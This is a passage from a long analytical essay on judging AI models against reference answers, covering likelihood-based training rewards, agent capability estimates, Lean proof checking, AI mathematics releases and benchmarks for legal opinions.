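One objection to OpenAI's record is that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a sample of code. Ivanov tested this with three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The choice of mixture made little difference to the result. Perplexities on individual datasets agreed less reliably than those on the mixtures, which is a reason to use many references rather than a few. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 19 models, and Ivanov doubts that it necessarily applies to the leading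 commercial models.

A footnote in the same post gives a counterexample to the whole approach. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable. If the reference answer were a proof that called a variable z, the model would never reproduce it, and its expected number of failed attempts would be infinite.

### Training a model on the probability of the answer

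Researchers have also used the probability of a reference answer as a reward in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a verifier rewards it if the answer is right. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the verifier. Its method, VeriFree, places the reference answer after the model's reasoning and uses the probability the model gives to that answer as the reward.

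Let q be this probability. If the model sampled an answer and a program gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise, the average reward would also be q. VeriFree gives a reward of q every time, so it has the same average with less noise. If q is 0.3, for instance, the exact-match reward would be 0 in 70% of samples. The equivalence holds only if the reference is the only answer that deserves a reward. Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree matched or beat training with a verifier on several tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics.

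For longer answers, multiplying token probabilities makes the reward fragile. If a four-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the product is 0.007, so one unexpected synonym removes nearly all the reward. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead used the average of the token probabilities, which is 0.68 in this case. They reported scores 7.6 points higher than VeriFree's on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems, and 7.5 points higher on Minerva, a mathematics set. RLPR also beat General-Reasoner, which depends on a trained verifier, by an average of 1.6 points across seven benchmarks.

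Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, took on answers that programs can't easily check, including proofs. Their method, JEPO, treats the reasoning as a hidden step between the question and the reference. The true log-likelihood of the reference is the logarithm of q averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. JEPO trains on a lower bound, which follows from Jensen's inequality:

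ln E[q] ≥ E[ln q].

Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two pieces of reasoning, which lead to the reference with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001. The left side is then −1.38 and the right side −3.80. The bound is lower because useless reasoning lowers an average of logarithms much more than an average of probabilities.

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, JEPO did about as well as training with a verifier. On data where a program could check only some of the answers, JEPO did better because it could learn from all of them. On proofs, it beat supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference. But Tang and colleagues judged that comparison by the likelihood of the human-written reference proofs, which JEPO trains the model to increase. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can prove more theorems.

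*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards of this family. Plain probability failed on long answers because the values were too close to zero for the model to learn from. The logarithm of the probability worked on both short and long answers. With checkable answers, it matched or beat the success rates from right-or-wrong rewards. With long answers, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, so the reasoning brought no clear benefit there. Other researchers have tried a related reward for predicting a novel's next chapter.

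These methods work better than the weak link between likelihood and pass rate would suggest because the training algorithm compares several pieces of reasoning for the same question, each followed by the same reference answer. The difficulty of guessing the author's wording is roughly the same for all of them, so it mostly cancels. It need not cancel in an evaluation that compares different problems, or models with different styles.

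The reward also suggests a way to improve the evaluation. An evaluator could score the reference after each of several pieces of the model's reasoning, rather than straight after the question, and average the probabilities. A model that gives the right sum a probability of 0.05 without working might give it 0.98 afterwards. For short answers, this would remove much of the unfairness to reasoning models. It wouldn't help much with a page of prose, where most of the improbability comes from wording that the model couldn't work out by reasoning about the problem.

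### Rare successes on agent tasks

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem with agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may succeed so rarely that hundreds of runs all fail. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate such small chances with human help.

One of their methods splits a task into milestones and starts the agent from each one, with the earlier work already done. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimated success rate for the whole task. If an agent passes each of three milestones one time in ten, the estimate is one in 1,000, and a few dozen runs per milestone are enough to get it. In their other method, expert best-of-N, the agent proposes N actions at a step and a human expert picks the best. They then lower the estimate to account for the expert's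 help.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method and expert best-of-N against real success rates. Both methods had less random error than running the agent many times, but both were biased. The milestone method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks, because an agent can succeed without following the route that the milestones assume. Expert best-of-N underestimated them on every task, and by a larger margin, which Højmark and colleagues attributed to the discount.

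Treating an expert's choice of action as the only correct one causes the same error as relying on a single reference answer, because other good actions count as failures. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the agent proposes ten actions, five of which would work. The agent's real chance of completing the task alone is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If the discount counts only the expert's pick as a success, the estimate is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, which is too low by a factor of nearly 10 million. Asking the expert to mark every acceptable action would remove most of this error, but the expert would then have to judge all ten proposals at every step.

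## Does reproducing a known proof show that a model can prove theorems?

Zhan and colleagues introduced the reference method with theorem proving as their example, because proofs of complex theorems are long and hard to check. If the known proof is sound, comparing attempts with it never lets a bad proof pass, which is an advantage over human and model graders.

Their published tests didn't include theorem proving, though. The closest test used MATH, where most answers are a number or an expression, and the models had to predict worked solutions token by token. Zhan and colleagues also argue that failure counts suit theorem proving because there the count "directly corresponds to computational cost". That is true of X, since a model that fails 50 times before finding a proof has used 51 attempts' worth of computing, but not of X*. Matching a page-long reference can take around 10⁷⁰ attempts,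 whereas OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result in the company's October 2026 release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

A model can also reproduce a proof because it has read it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models conjectures from recent mathematics papers and allowed web search on the first try. For nine of the resulting proofs, a later preprint had already settled the conjecture, and only three of the nine contained an independent argument. So counting matches to a public proof partly measures memory. An evaluator can prevent copying by using an unpublished proof, as First Proof does, but then the model has to match wording it has never seen, and the count mostly measures wording.

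### Proofs that take another route

AI systems often prove a theorem differently from the people who proved it first, as happened with the heat-equation problem in First Proof's second round. According to Jenne and colleagues, at least seven of that round's ten problems received a passing solution, and on three problems the AI argument differed from the known one.

Another case is ProofCouncil, a system in which one AI model writes a proof and another criticises it until both accept it. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026, *ProofCouncil*) tried it on 30 open problems from working mathematicians. It solved one completely, using an approach that the mathematician who contributed the problem hadn't expected, and the result went well beyond what that mathematician had hoped for from the project.

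These proofs would fail even if the rule ignored wording and accepted any version of the reference's argument. A reference count would therefore mark some of the most interesting results as failures.

The problem is even clearer with counterexamples. In 2026 an AI system helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps built from polynomials, such as three polynomials in three variables. It said that if the determinant of the map's matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample is a map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place. A computer can check this quickly by multiplying out the determinant and evaluating the map at the two points.

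Anyone who has one counterexample can make infinitely many more. For instance, replacing x with x + y² throughout gives a different map that fails in the same way. A program can check any of these maps almost instantly, so it would make no sense to count how many attempts a model needs to write one particular map.

### Conjectures with no answer key

An open problem has no reference answer, and the evaluator may not know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. To study this situation, Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from recent mathematics preprints that contained conjectures, then drew one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unresolved after that.

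The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. If even a modest share of the counterexamples are right, an evaluator who tried to write reference proofs of the conjectures would have spent much of the time trying to prove false statements.

No expert checked the 125 answers, so it is uncertain how many are right. Each answer was reviewed by a new instance of the model that wrote it, and 84% passed, but the two instances may well miss the same errors. Some counterexamples also seem to rely on careless phrasing in the conjectures. One model refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another offered a graph with a single vertex. The conjectures were probably meant to exclude such cases.

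The median cost per conjecture was about $0.97 for the first model, $0.41 for the second and $1.71 for the third, so all 410 runs would have cost about $400 at those prices. Paying specialists to judge 125 answers from many fields would cost far more.

### Letting a program check the proof

Reading a proof takes so long partly because a single sentence can invalidate it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for three problems from First Proof's first round. Each depended on an important claim that the model hadn't justified. In one, the model introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. An automatic search for such claims found them in only four of the eight.

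This isn't possible in Lean, where a mathematician writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. If the proof relies on a "fundamental result", that result must also be proved or explicitly stated as an assumption. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* that other programs can check an exported proof independently, so nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote it.

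Specialists used to take weeks or months to write such code for a research paper, but AI has changed that. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who introduced Taylor's post, suspects that this would have seemed unbelievable in 2024.

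Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, and a user would notice the mistake only when every attempt to prove it failed.

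The opposite mistake, making the formal statement easier than the intended one, is more dangerous. A model can prove the easier statement and the kernel will correctly accept the proof, but the intended theorem will still be unproved.

Checking a statement can be a lot of work when Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks the necessary definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. In the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the proof's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. This is one reason Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry about calls to formalise everything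 as fast as possible. They think a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage.

People have to check a Lean statement only once, however many attempts a model makes at proving it. The kernel can then judge 10,000 attempts without anyone reading a proof. People also check a reference answer only once per problem, which was supposed to be the reference method's great advantage. Lean saves about as much work while counting X itself, and it accepts a proof by any route.

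This works less well for some theorems. Checking a huge proof can take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and according to the Xena post, attempts to check it ran out of memory until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A model may also be able to prove a theorem in prose but not in Lean, in which case the count measures the narrower skill of writing formal proofs.

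An evaluator can test prose proofs by having agents translate them into Lean. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software that does this for the proofs in a statistics paper, following the paper's own argument step by step. Tested on the uncorrected versions of three published papers, the software found the known error in each. In one paper, a corollary relied on a bound on how fast a gradient grows, but the bound fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). The paper's authors had published a correction for the same range seven years after the paper.

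That would be an excellent way to check a reference proof before using it, but it's less suitable for thousands of attempts because each paper takes hours of agent work. Some checks are also inconclusive, for instance because Mathlib lacks something the proof needs. She and Wang don't count an inconclusive check against the paper, but an evaluator counting failures would have to decide how to treat it.

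### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest example of AI mathematics so far is a set of 722 manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, which the company published on October 6, 2026, with results on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on about 9% of them.

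About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and notes that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and a manuscript that comes with Lean code hasn't necessarily had its main result verified.

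Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 400 of the manuscripts had no code, so people have to read them. If they are no harder to referee than the solutions in First Proof's second round, thirty specialists working at the same pace could review them in about three weeks. That is a lot of work, but feasible for results on open problems.

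### What prose proofs cost

ProofCouncil, which finds and checks proofs without Lean, cost about $213 per attempt on problems that mathematicians sent in. On First Proof's second round it cost about $350 per problem, and referees judged its solutions to six of the ten problems correct, needing at most minor revisions. It submitted nothing for one problem because of technical faults. On the other nine, GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that handles most of ProofCouncil's work, solved four with a single query per problem, at about $12 per query.

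| | Total cost for nine problems | Solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 | $531 |
| Single query to GPT-5.5 Pro | about $108 | 4 | about $27 |

The two extra solutions therefore cost about $1,500 each, which a mathematician who badly wants a proof might consider cheap. That price covers many rounds of writing as well as criticism, so it doesn't show how much it would cost only to judge a proof. The system's critics also made mistakes. On one problem, a critic that had followed the work accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete proof, while new critics with no memory of the discussion rejected all seven. On another, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

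The mathematicians' feedback on the open problems was more encouraging. Of the 21 outputs they reviewed, five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two outputs solved an easier version of it. As with Lean, getting a valid proof was easier than making sure it proved the intended statement.

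### A reference as a guide for the grader

A grader can use a reference proof and still accept other proofs. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used reference proofs this way in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* to measure how much training on textbook proofs improves a model. They took 300 exercises, most of which require a proof, from 64 textbooks kept out of the training data. Each model wrote 16 solutions to every exercise.

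GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, graded the solutions. It received the exercise, the reference solution and the attempt split into numbered steps, and had to report the first step with an error. Its instructions described the reference as "an anchor, not the only acceptable proof" and allowed other methods, a different order of steps and valid shortcuts. Luna reviewed each solution eight separate times, and one reported error was enough to reject it. Each model tested therefore required 38,400 reviews, too many for a panel of mathematicians to do.

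To find out how good these verdicts were, Fang and colleagues had mathematicians grade 600 of the solutions without seeing Luna's decisions. After weighting the sample to represent all the solutions, they found that Luna and the mathematicians agreed 85.9% of the time. Two mathematicians who graded the same solutions agreed 89.4% of the time. The results depended heavily on how many of the eight reviews had found no error:

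| Reviews that found no error | Share of solutions | Share that mathematicians accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| None | 31.8% | 2.8% |

When exactly one review of a solution reported an error, that review was usually wrong. If Luna had also accepted these solutions, its overall agreement with the mathematicians would have risen to about 89%, almost the same as the mathematicians' agreement with each other. But it would also have accepted more bad proofs, which is worse than rejecting good ones when a model keeps trying until a proof is accepted.

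Even the strict rule isn't strict enough for long runs of attempts. By these figures, Luna accepted about 79% of the sound solutions and 7% of the unsound ones. If it had the same error rates on a hard theorem where only one attempt in a thousand is sound, the first proof it accepted would be unsound about 99% of the time. That is no better than a human judge who errs 5% of the time.

The figures don't show how much the reference helped, because Luna always had it. One case from ProofCouncil suggests that a reference can help. Referees had rejected its solution to a First Proof problem because the solution relied on a technical claim that it didn't prove and that its cited sources didn't support. When Schmitt and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade the solution without the human proof, it recommended only minor revisions. With the human proof, it identified a substantial missing component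 and recommended major revisions.

In that case the reference made the grader more accurate. But the same comparison could lead a grader to unfairly mark down an unusual proof for lacking that component, even if the proof doesn't need it. Fang and colleagues reported error rates by subject and by number of favourable reviews, but not by whether a solution followed the reference. A fair test would compare the grader's mistakes on the same proofs with and without the reference, separately for familiar and unfamiliar arguments.

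### Short formal proofs

Counting attempts to a reference is most defensible for short formal proofs, because there are fewer ways to write them, though usually still more than one. To prove in Lean that a + b = b + a for natural numbers, a model can cite the library result `Nat.add_comm` or use the automatic methods `omega` or `ring`. Suppose it writes these three proofs with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 and otherwise fails. Its chance of success is 0.95. The ratio k, which is the expected number of attempts to produce the reference divided by the expected number to produce any correct proof, is about 1.9 if the reference is the library result and 6.3 if it is `ring`. Both ratios are small compared with the billions that a page of prose can produce.

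An evaluator hardly needs a reference proof when the theorem is stated in Lean. Lean's kernel can check every attempt with very little computation, and Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so there is no reason to require a particular one.

A reference does become useful when a model succeeds too rarely for anyone to see it happen. Each known proof is one way to succeed, so the probabilities of different known proofs add up to a lower limit on the chance of success:

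p ≥ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ,

where q₁ to qₘ are the reference likelihoods of m different proofs that Lean has accepted. Suppose an evaluator knows one 30-token proof, and the model gives each token a typical probability of 0.7. The likelihood is then about 0.0000225, so the model needs at most about 44,000 failures on average to find some valid proof. If its real chance of success is no higher than that, 10,000 attempts would all fail about 80% of the time and give the evaluator very little to go on. Computing the likelihood takes one pass through the proof. For a model that reasons first, the evaluator would average the likelihood over several samples of its reasoning.

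Adding more known proofs can only raise the limit. A program could produce many by renaming variables or reordering independent steps, and Lean could check each one. The limit is still of little use for long proofs. At the same probability of 0.7 per token, a 300-token proof has a likelihood of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which is compatible with almost any level of ability.

Another option is to ask a question with only one right answer. Jenne and colleagues mention Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Each question has a unique, well-defined answer. If there is also only one accepted way to write the answer, X and X* are the same number, and the Scale-Invariance Assumption isn't needed. But the model then only has to give the right answer, which it may do without being able to prove it.

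## Can one judge's opinion stand for good legal writing?

Zhan and colleagues proposed judges' opinions as references for legal writing, but in their published tests only the American texts were opinions. These came from federal and state courts and were taken from FreeLaw, part of a large public collection of training text called the Pile. The French and Chinese texts were legal codes. All the tests were scored by token ranks, like the other writing tests, and all the results were at the Limited Level.

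### Reciting the law and applying it

The legislature chooses the exact wording of each article in a legal code, so if the task is to recite an article, the reference is the only acceptable answer. Zhan and colleagues say that the French and Chinese tests check memory, and they conclude from the poor results that memorising legal texts is harder than it sounds. But legislatures amend their codes, so a model can lose points for accurately reciting an earlier version.

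A judge who writes an opinion has to work out which facts matter, find the rules that govern them and explain the result. A model could have memorized a whole civil code and still be unable to do any of this, while another might write a sound opinion if it could consult the code.

The American test mixes the two abilities because opinions contain a lot of standard text. For example, a paragraph on when a court may decide a case without a trial usually quotes the same procedural rule and the same few Supreme Court decisions. A model that has read many such paragraphs can predict a new one without understanding the case.

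The test also starts late in the opinion. In *CLERC*, Hou, Weller and colleagues (2024) collected 1.84 million documents from American federal cases, averaging 2,279 words, and observed that they usually begin with the facts and turn to legal analysis later. If the program scores nothing in the first 1,000 words, it skips nearly half of an average document. Many American judges also state the result in their opening paragraphs, so the model often only has to continue an argument whose conclusion it has already seen.

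### A dog in a hot car

Nina Ross left a dog in a car for over an hour on a hot day, and a court convicted her of animal cruelty. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a majority of an appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned the conviction. They held that the evidence didn't prove beyond a reasonable doubt that leaving the dog in the car would harm it. They cited a 1970 decision that reversed a conviction for leaving a dog outside in the cold.

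Judge Joshua Deahl argued in dissent that everyone knows a hot car is dangerous for a dog, whereas the danger of cold weather is less clear. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein discuss the case in *Generative Misinterpretation* because Deahl put both situations to ChatGPT. It gave a clear yes for the hot car and, in effect, "it depends" for the cold.

The question of who won the appeal has one right answer, but a test of whether someone can write a good legal opinion should accept both the majority opinion and the dissent. It would be strange to say that Deahl had failed that test.

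Suppose a model writes a sound opinion for overturning the conviction 25% of the time, a sound opinion for upholding it 55% of the time, and a faulty opinion the remaining 20%. It fails 0.25 times on average before writing a sound opinion. If the evaluator accepts only sound opinions that overturn the conviction, as the majority did, the average rises to three failures. If the evaluator uses Deahl's dissent as the reference instead, the average is about 0.8. These averages count a sound opinion as a success however it is worded. The model would need around 10⁵²⁸ attempts to reproduce either opinion word for word, assuming a length of about 3,000 tokens and a perplexity of 1.5.

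Token ranks have the opposite problem, because who wins the appeal hardly affects the score. Suppose the majority opinion is the reference and it says "the evidence was insufficient". If the model ranks "sufficient" first and "insufficient" second, that counts as one failure. Deciding the appeal the other way therefore adds no more failures than choosing "dog" where the judge wrote "animal".

Judges who agree on the result can still give different reasons. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the court had to decide whether an insurance policy that covered landscaping also covered the allegedly careless installation of a trampoline. The majority resolved the case without deciding what "landscaping" means. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the word's ordinary meaning and whether language models could help judges find it. Judges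 also disagree about method. Some refuse on principle to consult a statute's legislative history, while others encourage it.

An evaluator could add such separate opinions as references for free, but these few extra texts would make little difference. A model is about as unlikely to reproduce a dissent word for word as it is to reproduce the majority opinion.

### Comparing a model's paragraph with the judge's

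CLERC includes a test in which a model writes one paragraph of a real opinion. The model receives everything the judge wrote before that paragraph, along with passages from the cases the judge cited in it. A program then compares the model's paragraph with the judge's. These are the results for two of the four models tested:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in single words with the judge's paragraph (0 to 100) | 26.8 | 25.2 |
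| Share of the judge's citations that the model included | 89.9% | 62.6% |
| Share of the model's citations that the judge also used | 52.8% | 33.4% |
| Share of the model's citations that came from outside the material | 6.4% | 4.6% |

Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably invent fewer citations, but the wording results are still informative. Even with the judge's preceding text, the overlap was only about a quarter, including words like "the" and "of". The two models' overlap scores were also nearly the same, although GPT-4o found far more of the right cases. Of the four models, GPT-4o had both the highest overlap and the highest rate of citations from outside the material.

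Comparing citations has its own weakness, because a paragraph can cite the correct case and still add nothing to the argument. In one case, the judge cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber* to show that a corporate officer can be personally liable for mishandling a pension plan's money. Llama-3-8B cited the same case, but for a general definition of a fiduciary that the opinion had already given.

Several of the same researchers then asked which differences from the judge's paragraph are errors. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) calls any difference a gap. Some gaps are errors, such as a claim that the cited case doesn't support. Others, called target mismatches, are harmless differences in organisation. In one example, the judge simply listed four authorities, while the model explained what each case contributed.

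They labelled 40 paragraphs with the help of legal experts and used half as examples for an automatic detector, itself a language model. On the other half, the best detector scored 67% on F1, a measure that combines missed gaps and false alarms. They then ran a detector on 500 paragraphs from each of two models, and it found errors in about 80% of the paragraphs.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of k, the number of attempts needed to match the reference divided by the number needed for any acceptable answer. An acceptable paragraph here has no gaps or only target mismatches, and a match is a paragraph with no gaps at all, which is much looser than identical wording. The last three rows of this table assume that a model has the same chance on every paragraph:

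| | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable paragraphs | 20.5% | 18.0% |
| Paragraphs that match the judge's | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Expected failures before an acceptable paragraph | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Expected failures before a match | 26 | 21 |
| k | 5.6 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o is slightly better at writing acceptable paragraphs but slightly worse at matching the judge, so a reference count would rank the two models in the wrong order. The reversal could easily be due to chance, since each model had only about 20 matches and the detector makes mistakes. The finding that most acceptable paragraphs didn't match is more reliable. Even with this loose definition, a reference count would fail roughly four out of five of GPT-4o's acceptable paragraphs.

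### Scoring the decision

Researchers who work on Chinese judgments have moved from comparing wording towards comparing decisions. In *JuDGE*, Su, Hu and Li (2025) ask a model to write a complete judgment from the facts of a case and use the court's real judgment as the reference. *JUSTICE* (2026) uses this benchmark to test a way of generating judgments. Some of the measures it lists check whether the model's judgment has the same criminal charges, articles of law, prison terms and fines as the court's. Two others, METEOR and BERTScore, compare the texts as a whole.

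JuDGE covers 501 criminal cases. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, extended the approach to 3,462 judgments, of which 1,650 are civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative. The model receives the background and the court's findings of fact, and has to write the reasoning and the ruling. A language model extracts the legally important elements from the result, and fixed formulas turn them into scores. For fines and prison terms, the score is

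1 − |a − b|/max(a, b),

where a is the model's figure and b is the court's.

This catches errors that a comparison of wording would miss. If a model copied a judgment exactly, except that it changed the prison term from 36 months to 63, nearly all the text would still match, but the score for the prison term would be only 0.57.

The score still depends on what one court decided. If the law allows any sentence up to 36 months and the court imposed the maximum, a model that chose 30 months would score 0.83 even though its sentence was lawful. A fairer test would check whether the sentence falls within the legal range and whether the reasons support it. A reference works better for elements with one right answer, such as whether the defendant legally counts as a repeat offender.

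Hu, Kong and colleagues found that models specialised in law had no consistent advantage over general ones, and that models generally did better on criminal cases than on civil or administrative ones. Civil and administrative cases may be harder. They may also give the court more freedom in how to resolve the dispute, in which case some of the lower scores reflect reasonable disagreement with the court.

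### Judging an answer point by point

Another option is to use no reference answer. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review a legal answer. The lawyers typically break it into separate claims, check whether each is true and relevant, and look for important omissions. LeMAJ has a language model review answers to questions about contracts in the same way.

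In one example, the question is about a contract's payment terms. The answer makes two correct, relevant points and one irrelevant one, and it leaves out that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. So two thirds of its points are relevant, and it includes two thirds of the points it should. LeMAJ combines these figures into a relevance score of 0.67.

Enguehard and colleagues compared such scores with lawyers' ratings of relevance on two sets of contract questions. One came from their company and the other from LegalBench, a public legal benchmark. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

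| Method | Needs a reference? | Company's questions | LegalBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | No | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| BLEU-4 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| BARTScore | Yes | 0.11 | 0.21 |

BARTScore is the closest of these to a reference likelihood, because it uses a language model to calculate how probable one text is given the other. It agreed with the lawyers only weakly. (The probabilities come from a separate model, though, rather than from the model that wrote the answer.)

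LeMAJ did better than every method that compares texts, but its correlation of 0.37 with the lawyers' ratings accounts for only about 14% of the variation in those ratings, so it is a poor substitute for a lawyer. The task was also easier than judging an opinion, because LeMAJ could check each point against the contract. In *Ross*, the judges disagreed about the decisive point, whether the danger of a hot car needs proof. A grader would have to decide the appeal to mark either side's view as incorrect.

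Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, that neither text similarity nor grading by language models is good enough for legal writing. Small differences in wording can change the legal meaning, and a model that is poor at legal reasoning may not be able to judge another model's reasoning. They recommend rubrics written by legal experts that assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their criticism of text similarity is notable because two of them, Yiqun Liu and Qingyao Ai, also worked on the Survival Game.

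Opinions on either side of a case can satisfy the same rubric. For *Ross*, the rubric might require the opinion to state the standard of proof correctly, deal with the 1970 decision and explain whether common knowledge can replace testimony. An expert would need to write only one rubric per case, but someone would still have to apply it to every attempt.

### What is an opinion for?

Whether any of these tests can show that a model is fit to judge depends partly on what a legal opinion is for. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, an American appellate lawyer, gave the model Claude the parties' written arguments from Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide them. Grimmelman and colleagues recount that Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of 37 cases, or 73%. Unikowsky considered its other answers reasonable and was often "more persuaded by Claude's analysis than the Supreme Court's". He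 concluded that Claude could already do a justice's job.

The 73% is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 37 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 85%. The Supreme Court also reverses the lower court in roughly 70% of the cases it hears, so a program that always answered "reverse" would do about as well. But the model was far weaker than today's, so a poor result would tell us little about what models can do now.

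Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, also enthusiasts, built an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus.ai, in which they have a financial interest, and tested it on 100 invented disputes. People used a simple rubric, which needs no reference opinion, to check whether the authorities it cited existed and were relevant, and whether its opinions fully resolved the disputes.

Grimmelmann and colleagues think these experiments measure the wrong thing. They point out that if Unikowsky prefers Claude's answer when it differs from the Court's, he can no longer use the Court's decisions as the answer key. He would then need another standard of good judging, and evidence that Claude meets it.

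Grimmelman and colleagues' main argument is that a well-argued opinion is no longer good evidence that a judge thought the case through. It used to be, because such an opinion was hard to write otherwise, but a language model can write a persuasive one for whichever side the user names. They contrast law with mathematics, where a correct proof would still be correct if its author said it came from God. A judge who said the same about a ruling would undermine it, however well the opinion argued for it. In their view, a court's authority comes from reasoning in good faith, and the opinion only records that reasoning.

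Grimmelmann and colleagues also have evidence that a model's legal answers can depend on differences in wording that should make no difference. In *Snell*, Newsom had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. The researchers put the questions to an older OpenAI model 1,000 times. With Newsom's wording, it answered yes twice as often as no. When they changed the first question to "whats landscaping mean?", it answered no six times as often as yes. Counting only yes and no answers, the expected number of failures before a yes is 0.5 with Newsom's wording and 6 with the casual wording.

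Under either view, an evaluator has little reason to match texts. If Unikowsky is right that an opinion's persuasiveness is what matters, a reference count would wrongly fail a persuasive opinion that differs from the Court's. Unikowsky himself proposes running a few hundred past cases through a model and comparing the outcomes, which requires no matching of prose. If Grimmelman and colleagues are right, matching the Court's opinion proves even less, because a model could do it from memory without any legal reasoning.

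The process argument seems strongest against letting a model decide cases. It is weaker against having a model draft an opinion for a judge who then works through the case and takes responsibility for the result. Grimmelmann and colleagues themselves can imagine models helping draft contracts and briefs under proper supervision. For that kind of work, the quality of the text matters a lot, and a rubric is a reasonable way to measure it.

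An evaluator can also get some evidence about a model's reasoning by changing the facts of a case. The survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues describes JudiFair, a benchmark that turns 1,100 Chinese judicial documents into 177,100 versions by changing details such as the defendant's sex. If changing only a legally irrelevant detail changes the sentence, the model's reasoning is flawed, however persuasive its explanation. An evaluator can also change a fact that should matter. In *Ross*, lowering the temperature from 98 to 60 degrees Fahrenheit should make a conviction harder to justify. A lawyer decides once which changes should matter, and a program can then compare the outcomes of any number of attempts.

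## Does reproducing a literary work show literary ability?

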